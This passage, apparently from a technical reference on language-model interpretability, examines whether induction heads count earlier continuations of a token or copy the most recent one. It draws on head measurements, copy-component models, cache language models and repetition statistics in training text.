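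The table therefore shows what each choice adds to a count. It does not directly compare counting with copying, which would require the accuracy of each rule on its own or a baseline that doesn't count. The larger gain from the latest occurrence suggests that recency carries information that a count leaves out, but it does not show that the model ignores frequency.

The order of the lower rows is also uncertain. The gain from the most frequent continuation nearly quadrupled when Oskin swapped the halves. In the second test, this gain was only 0.12 points below that from the latest occurrence, and four novels are too few to tell whether such a difference would appear in others.

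### When the heads are right and the longest match is wrong

The reader heads and the longest-match rule chose the same occurrence in 44% of the heads' predictions in the first test and 51% in the second. Oskin then looked at the cases in which the heads' choice gave the model's top token and the rule's choice did not. These made up about a tenth of the heads' predictions, or 4,531 in the first test and 2,614 in the second.

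| The occurrence that the heads chose | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| It was the latest one | 40% | 35% |
| The token before it differed from the one before the current token | 78% | 80% |
| Median distance from the current token | 72 tokens | 127 tokens |
| Distance exceeded in a tenth of cases | 695 tokens | 870 tokens |

The heads chose the latest occurrence in 40% of these cases, which may be well above chance. If a token has ten earlier occurrences, a random choice would be the latest one 10% of the time. The figures are compatible with a preference for recent text, but not with a strict rule of always choosing the latest match.

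In Oskin's first example, after "to pay the", the heads pointed to "to tell the coach", from the same scene. In his second, after "said the", they pointed to "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. He concludes that the heads choose by content, such as a shared scene or character, as the adaptive heads of Saanum and colleagues do when they use the Alamo to choose between San Antonio and San Francisco.

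Some of these choices may have a simpler explanation. "To pay the" and "to tell the" share the word "to" but differ in the word before "the". The longest-match rule compares words backward from "the" and stops at the first mismatch, so it ignores the "to", whereas the estimator in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* would also give it weight. This explains the second example less well, because "said" is at a different distance from "the" in each phrase.

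The way Oskin selected the cases also favours short matches. If one occurrence matches the current context for several tokens, the longest-match rule usually chooses it, so cases where the rule fails tend to have little overlap. He did not measure how often the *other* earlier occurrences had a different preceding token. If about 80% of them did too, the figures in the table would not be evidence of the heads' preferences.

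If "sergeant" has followed "the" four times, a head can attend to any of the four occurrences and give the same prediction. A head that chooses an older occurrence may therefore still predict the word that followed the latest one.

### How attention grows with the match

Oskin also measured how attention to a continuation depends on the number of matching tokens before it. A match of one token means that only the current token agrees, and a match of two means that the token before it also agrees. He divided the attention by the head's average attention to tokens at the same distance, so a general tendency to attend to nearby tokens does not affect the result. A value of 1 means no preference.

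| | One token | Two tokens | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, weighted by their attention | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| Head 18-0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Head 20-6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| Head 20-20 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Oskin interprets this as the same exponential weighting that appears in small models trained on Markov chains. Longer matches get more attention, but the growth slows after two tokens. Across all heads, a second matching token multiplies attention by 2.2, and matches of three or more tokens add only another factor of 1.2. In the 13 reader heads common to both tests, the second token multiplies attention by between 2 and 8.5, while longer matches change it by a factor of between 0.8 and 1.3.

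These heads therefore distinguish two-token matches from one-token matches much more clearly than they distinguish longer matches from two-token ones. The exponential rule can fit this pattern if agreement on the third token back has little strength. In the most selective heads, the 100% limit on attention to one token may also contribute.

With the measured weights, a continuation that follows several short matches can outweigh one that follows a single longer match. In D A C E A B E A B E A B D A, C follows one two-token match and B follows three one-token matches. If the averages over all heads applied to each occurrence, C would have a weight of 3.80 and B a total of 5.13, so B would get 57% of the attention on the four continuations. With the values for head 18-0, C would get 74%. In that head, it would take about nine one-token matches to outweigh one two-token match, compared with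 only three in the average over all heads.

However, the averages don't show how a head divides its attention among equally good matches. If a token has ten continuations, their average is 1.71 when each has a value of 1.71, but also when one has 8.1 and the other nine have 1. The head counts in the first case and favours one occurrence in the second.

Four of the 13 reader heads are not induction heads in the strict sense, because they attend more to the earlier occurrence than to its continuation. When only the current token matches, head 15-21, for example, gives earlier occurrences 16.3 times its average attention and continuations 2.1 times. Oskin's rule copies the continuation in either case, but in the model a later head would have to retrieve it, as in the alternative mechanism that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2.

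### Why a counting head could go unnoticed

The rule copies from a single occurrence, so it discards how the heads divide their attention. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 lead to the same choice as weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, although the effective number of occurrences is about 1.1 in the first case and 4.0 in the second.

A perfect counting head attends equally to all the earlier occurrences. Any slight difference in attention between them would be arbitrary, so a rule that picked the occurrence with the most attention would do about as well as one that picked at random. A search for the heads whose chosen occurrence best predicts the model's output would therefore tend to miss counting heads. The 16 reader heads are probably among the more selective in the model, and their behaviour is a poor guide to the rest.

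The five heads that clearly favour one-token matches and treat longer matches about the same are more likely to be counting, since a head that counts continuations of the current token alone should behave this way. But Oskin does not report how evenly these five divide their attention among occurrences.

He also did not switch off any of the heads in the census, so although the reader heads' attention predicts the model's output, the results don't show that it causes that output. The census covers one model and one kind of writing. Program code and legal documents repeat long exact phrases more often than novels do, so the longest-match rule might fit the heads' choices better there.

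### Models with a separate copying component

If a model has another way to copy, it may need fewer induction heads. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, tested this by adding a component to the output of otherwise ordinary language models. The component gives each earlier position a weight. As with an induction head's share of attention, the weights of positions that hold the same token add up, which gives each token $v$ a probability $p_{\text{copy}}(v)$. The model then mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

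$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

The component sets a new $\lambda$ at each position. Unlike an induction head, it can point to any earlier token, not only to those that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Despite its name, it can count as well as copy. It is trained only on the ordinary next-token loss, which doesn't force it to do either.

Godey and Artzi trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with and without the component. They computed induction scores on 64 random tokens repeated once, and classed every head that scored above 0.3 as an induction head. The models without the component had 13 to 15 such heads out of 768, and the models with it had 4. The models with the component also predicted the repeated half better, which suggests that the component had taken over some of the copying.

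We cannot tell from the induction score whether the heads that disappeared counted or copied. How many heads qualify also depends heavily on the threshold. In Mistral-7B, 107 of 1,024 heads gave one-token matches at least three times their average attention. In a passage of 2,048 tokens, three times the average can still be less than 1% of a head's attention, far below the 30% that Godey and Artzi required.

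The component also changes how the rest of the model learns. In 135-million-parameter models, it lowered the loss by 0.031 nats per token. When Godey and Artzi stopped its training signal from reaching the rest of the model, the improvement shrank to 0.008 nats. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from better training of the other layers, which may also partly explain why there were fewer induction heads.

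The component copies from distant text as well as recent text. In documents of up to 16,000 tokens, the average distance to the positions it copied from grew almost in proportion to the length of the text so far, and exceeded 2,000 tokens in a model whose ordinary attention covers only the last 256. With a recency weighting that falls by a fixed factor per token, the average distance would level off. The latest-match rule is harder to exclude, because the latest occurrence of a rare word can also be thousands of tokens back.

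Godey and Artzi also added a similar mechanism to ordinary models after training. This cache compares the model's final internal vector at the current position, $h_t$, with the vectors at earlier positions, and promotes the tokens that followed similar ones:

$$p_{\text{cache}}(v) \propto \sum_{s<t:\,x_{s+1}=v} \exp(\theta\, h_t^\top h_s)$$

Like the matching strength $b$ in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, $\theta$ determines how much the closest matches outweigh the rest. Godey and Artzi tuned both $\theta$ and the cache's share of the prediction, and the best share was at most 0.2%. Adding the cache left the perplexity of the full-attention model at 9.17, while the model trained with the copying component had a perplexity of 9.06.

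The fixed counting layers of Akyürek and colleagues did lower perplexity, but they matched exact tokens, and the models were trained with them from the start. The cache may have failed because the models already made good use of earlier continuations, or because similarity between their final vectors is a poor way to find the occurrences that matter.

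## When counting predicts text better than copying

How a model should weigh a token's earlier continuations depends on whether their probabilities change over the text. If the continuations are independent draws with fixed probabilities, as in a Markov chain, an old occurrence is as informative as a recent one. In ordinary text, one continuation may dominate for a few pages before another replaces it, which makes the latest occurrence a better guide than earlier ones.

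### Accuracy on a simple source

The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose a token has two possible continuations, B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25, and the source draws one independently each time. After enough occurrences, B is the most frequent, so a predictor that always chooses the most frequent continuation is right 75% of the time. A predictor that copies the latest continuation is right only when two independent draws agree, which has probability

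$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

Now suppose the source keeps the last continuation with probability $q$ and otherwise makes a new draw, which may produce the same continuation again. B still makes up 75% of the continuations in the long run. The most frequent continuation is therefore still right 75% of the time, while the latest one is right with probability

$$q + (1-q)\,0.625$$

This exceeds 0.75 once $q$ is greater than 1/3.

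| Chance $q$ of keeping the last continuation | Most frequent is right | Latest is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 70% |
| 1/3 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 96% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At $q = 1$ the continuation never changes, so the rules make the same prediction. The middle column jumps from 75% to 100% because the figures assume a very long history. In a short text with $q = 0.9$, the continuation changes so rarely that the most frequent continuation is often also the latest.

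If the more common continuation has probability $p$ instead of 0.75, the threshold is $q = 1 - 1/(2p)$. It is 0.44 for $p = 0.9$ and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0.5, so copying does better with only a little persistence when the continuations are about equally common. The chains that Edelman and colleagues drew from a flat Dirichlet distribution have no persistence. With two tokens, predicting the most frequent continuation would be right 75% of the time on average, compared with 67% for copying the latest one.

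### Log loss and confident copying

Accuracy treats all wrong guesses alike. Language models train instead on log loss, which depends on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Pure copying gives zero probability to every token except the one it copies, so a single miss makes the loss infinite. *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (2017) avoids this by mixing every model's predictions with a uniform distribution before measuring perplexity.

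A more cautious predictor could assign a probability of 0.9 to the latest continuation and 0.1 to the other. On the source above, a counting predictor assigns 0.75 to B and 0.25 to C, and its average loss is 0.562 nats per prediction for any $q$ below 1. The table shows how persistent the source must be for copying to achieve a lower loss.

| Probability given to the latest continuation | Loss at $q = 0$ (nats) | Copying has the lower loss if |
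|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | $q$ > 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | $q$ > 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 1.73 | $q$ > 0.68 |
| 1 | infinite | $q$ = 1 |

Combining the rules can also lower log loss, even when it doesn't improve accuracy. At $q = 1/3$, counting and copying are each right 75% of the time, and no other predictor is right more often. They also have the same log loss, 0.562 nats, if copying gives the latest continuation a probability of 0.75. But a predictor that gives a third of the probability to the latest continuation and divides the rest according to the counts has a loss of 0.511 nats.

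These figures apply to a model's final prediction. Log loss rules out pure copying by the whole model, but a single head could still purely copy, because other components can keep some probability on the alternatives.

### How often earlier continuations return

In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) argue that next-token distributions are harder to learn when they spread probability over more tokens. They found an exception in a group of positions with unusual contexts, where a model with one billion parameters still agreed closely with one with 13 billion. To explain this, they measured repetition in 100,000 sequences of 512 tokens from Dolma, a large collection of training text.

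The last column below divides the third column by the second. It gives the share of recurring contexts in which the next token had followed the same context before.

| Context | Context had occurred before | Next token had followed it before | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, most positions | 47% | 11.2% | 24% |
| Last two tokens, most positions | 11% | 3.4% | 31% |
| Last token, exceptional positions | 74% | 61% | 82% |
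| Last two tokens, exceptional positions | 36% | 33% | 92% |

At most positions, a rule that chooses among the earlier continuations of the current token would be wrong at least three quarters of the time. Matching a second token as well helps only a little, and such matches are much less common. A head that strongly promotes earlier continuations at every recurrence would usually promote the wrong token, so it needs something like the pseudo-counts from an attention sink, or correction from other components.

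Earlier continuations are far more reliable at the exceptional positions. Zucchet and colleagues' examples include "il" after "Tro", part of the name Troilus in Shakespeare, and a piece of the name Abimelech in the Bible. Such fragments usually have the same continuation throughout a text. They are close to the case $q = 1$, so induction is very useful, but it makes no difference whether the head counts or copies.

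Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, removed the incentive to learn induction while training a one-billion-parameter model on the Pile, a mixed collection of text. Their method, HAPAX, leaves out of the loss every token that completes a pair of adjacent tokens already present in the context. This excluded 31.7% of all tokens, or 52.5% when they also treated sufficiently similar tokens as matches.

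Şahin and colleagues describe the 31.7% as the positions that induction could have predicted correctly. For a rule that predicts a single continuation, this is an upper limit. In A B A C A D A B, the last B completes a repeated pair, so it would count towards the 31.7%. But the latest-match rule predicts D there, and the counting rule divides its prediction equally between B, C and D. The figure is therefore not evidence for either rule over the other.

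The experiment does show that repeated pairs are much of the reason models form induction heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, reports that 12 of the 128 heads in the normally trained model reached an induction score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with only one in the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model was also 66% less accurate, in relative terms, at continuing repeated random sequences.

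### How much repetition induction heads need

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) varied the amount of repetition instead of removing it from the loss. It measured repetition by *frequency*, the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, and *reliability*, the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by a token that also followed an earlier occurrence. In A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so reliability is 0.5.

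Both numbers vary widely between collections of training text and rise with the length of the sequence. These are averages for text that the GPT-2 tokenizer had split into tokens:

| Collection | Frequency, 64 tokens | Reliability, 64 tokens | Frequency, 512 tokens | Reliability, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 (web text) | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| FineWeb (web text) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
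| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The values for Dolma at 512 tokens are close to those of Zucchet and colleagues. In the Pile, an earlier continuation recurs about half the time, so learning induction is more useful for a model trained on the Pile than for one trained on CC-100.

To control the two numbers, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial sequences of 64 tokens from the statistics of token pairs in CC-100. The first half of each sequence contained no repeated tokens. In the second half, the generator produced recurrences with a chosen frequency and reliability. Aoyama and colleagues trained a two-layer model on each of 60 combinations and recorded its highest induction score. Reliability affected the score more than twice as strongly as frequency did, and the fitted boundary between models with and without induction heads was

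$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The boundary falls from a reliability of 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 to 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5. Even very frequent recurrences therefore don't produce induction heads if the earlier continuations rarely repeat.

The boundary does not carry over directly to natural text. At CC-100's average frequency in 64-token sequences, the boundary is at a reliability of 0.30, more than four times the dataset's average of 0.07. Yet induction heads did form in models trained on CC-100 with that context length. The averages probably hide the patterns that matter. The generator applied the same reliability to every token, but in natural text a name may be completed the same way every time while what follows "the" keeps changing. Sequences of natural text also vary greatly in how repetitive they are.

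Aoyama and colleagues also selected natural sequences of 64 tokens to vary the share that contained any repeated pair. The heads became stronger as that share rose. No induction heads formed when only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated pair.

These experiments show when matching earlier tokens is worthwhile, but not how a head should weigh several matches. When tokens rarely recur, a repeated token usually has only one earlier continuation, so counting and copying agree. With more recurrences, the generator chose among the earlier continuations using CC-100's pair statistics, regardless of how often or how recently each had appeared in the sequence. Those statistics were the same in every sequence, so a model could memorise them instead of estimating them from the context. The induction score also would not have distinguished counting from copying.

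### Word counts as a guide to recurrence

An older measurement looks more like direct support for counting. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) divided 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia into windows of 1,024 tokens. They found that the more times a word had already occurred in a window, the more likely it was to come next.

However, they counted how often each word had occurred, not how often it had followed a particular token. Part of the rise also occurs because common words reach high counts. A word that has already occurred 40 times is probably "the" or "of", which would be likely to come next whatever the preceding text contained. The curve would therefore rise even if each word had its own fixed probability.

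Yan and colleagues also tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They repeated a short sequence up to 20 times, keeping two adjacent tokens fixed and replacing the others with new random tokens each time. The probability the models gave the second fixed token after the first rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. A latest-match head of constant strength would have had its full effect after one repetition, so the models seem to have accumulated evidence. But the first token always had the same continuation, so the test doesn't show how the models would have divided their prediction between two different continuations.

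### Cache language models

Speech recognition researchers used recent word counts to predict text decades before transformers. *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words* (Kuhn, 1988) added a cache to a conventional language model. For each part of speech, the cache stored the last 200 words and gave each a probability proportional to its count. In preliminary tests, giving the cache a weight of 0.2 multiplied the probability of the correct noun by 2.3 on average.

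That cache ignored the preceding word. *A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition* (Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues, 1991) counted which words had followed the current word and the current pair of words in the last 1,000 words. It mixed these counts with single-word counts and a fixed model. This method counts continuations after matches of several lengths, as do the n-gram layers that Akyürek and colleagues later inserted into transformers.

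On seven dictated documents, the fixed model alone had a perplexity of 262. Adding recent counts of single words lowered it to 230, and also adding counts of recent continuations lowered it to 202. Perplexity fell to 190 when the cache gave more weight to what had followed the last word and less to what had followed the last two. The documents contained only about 4,000 words, so the exact values are uncertain, but the results suggest that it was useful to count how often each word had followed a single matching word.

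*Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) replaced exact matching with similarity between a network's internal vectors. *Information-Weighted Neural Cache Language Models for ASR* (2018) points out that such a cache makes "Fu" much more likely after "Du" in an article about the poet Du Fu. An induction head would do the same. On WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 99.3 to 81.6 with the last 100 positions in the cache, and to 68.9 with the last 2,000.

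The larger cache did better, so older text was still useful. But a larger cache also contains contexts and words that a smaller one lacks, so the comparison doesn't show that an old occurrence helps when a recent one is available. The network was an LSTM, which is a recurrent model, and a similar cache did not help Godey and Artzi's transformer with full attention.

### Letting old counts decay

*Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache* (Clarkson and Robinson, 1997) compared even counting with recency weighting on the British National Corpus, 100 million words of written and spoken English. One cache weighted all words in a window equally. The other had no length limit, but each word's weight fell exponentially with its distance from the current position.

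| Cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 165.52 |
| Last 50 words, equal weights | 152.59 |
| Last 500 words, equal weights | 144.73 |
| Last 2,000 words, equal weights | 145.56 |
| Unlimited, decay of 0.005 per word | 141.75 |

The best cache with equal weights lowered the loss by 0.134 nats per word, and exponential decay lowered it by another 0.021. Most of the benefit therefore came from counting recent words, and a smaller part from favouring the latest ones. The best decay rate was slow, halving a word's weight about every 139 words. At that rate, the earlier formula for the effective number of occurrences gives about 400 words.

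If the decay in Clarkson and Robinson's cache also suited continuations, then for a token that recurred every 50 words, each continuation would get 78% of the weight of the one after it. The prediction would draw on the equivalent of about eight occurrences rather than copy the latest. But their cache counted words regardless of context, so the best decay for continuations could be faster. It would also differ between a novel and a list of updated values.

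*Modelling Word-Pair Relations in a Category-Based Language Model* (Niesler and Woodland, 1997) found a similar decline for related words, with the probability of a word falling exponentially towards a constant as its distance from a correlated earlier word grows.

The advantage of counting may be smaller when only the top-ranked word matters. Clarkson and Robinson (1998), in *The Applicability of Language Model Adaptation for the Broadcast News Task*, note that adaptive models consistently reduce perplexity but seldom reduce speech recognition errors by a corresponding amount. In earlier recognition tests by Jelinek and colleagues, the cache did lower the error rate, but counting continuations was only very slightly better than counting single words.

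### Which heads training should favour

These results suggest that training on text should not favour a single rule. Where induction is most reliable, as in completing a name, earlier occurrences usually have the same continuation. Counting and copying heads then reduce the loss equally, so which one a model learns depends on which circuit is easier to learn or more useful elsewhere. The minimal induction circuit gives equal weight to all matches, so counting needs no extra components.

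Where a token has had several continuations, the loss should favour heads that use more of the preceding context. When that context doesn't show which continuation is likely, a count weighted mildly towards recent occurrences is a reasonable default, judging by the cache results. The best weighting will differ between tokens and kinds of text, so a model can benefit from several heads with different weightings. This fits the variety that Saanum and Schulz found within one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, although they examined only one phrase.

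To make the prediction more precise, one could take each position where the current token has already had at least two different continuations and check whether the next token is the latest of them, the most frequent, both or neither. The reliability measure of Aoyama and colleagues and the 31.7% from the HAPAX study don't separate these cases, because both count a match with any earlier continuation.

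The effect of drifting continuations on training is also uncertain. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained transformers and recurrent networks on sources whose probabilities stayed constant between changes at hidden points. The networks' predictions came close to those of Bayesian methods that infer when the changes occurred. Transformers can therefore learn to discount outdated evidence when doing so improves their predictions on the training data, but the result concerns those predictions, not the weights of individual heads.

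None of these studies compared the induction heads of otherwise identical models, one trained on stationary continuations and the other on drifting ones. A test could train both models on the simple source at the start of this section, with new probabilities for each sequence, using $q = 0$ for one model and $q = 0.5$ for the other. After ten occurrences of a token, an ideal head in the $q = 0$ model would spread its attention evenly, for an effective number of occurrences of 10. In the $q = 0.5$ model, it should put roughly half its attention on the latest continuation and spread the rest over all ten, for an effective number of about 3.
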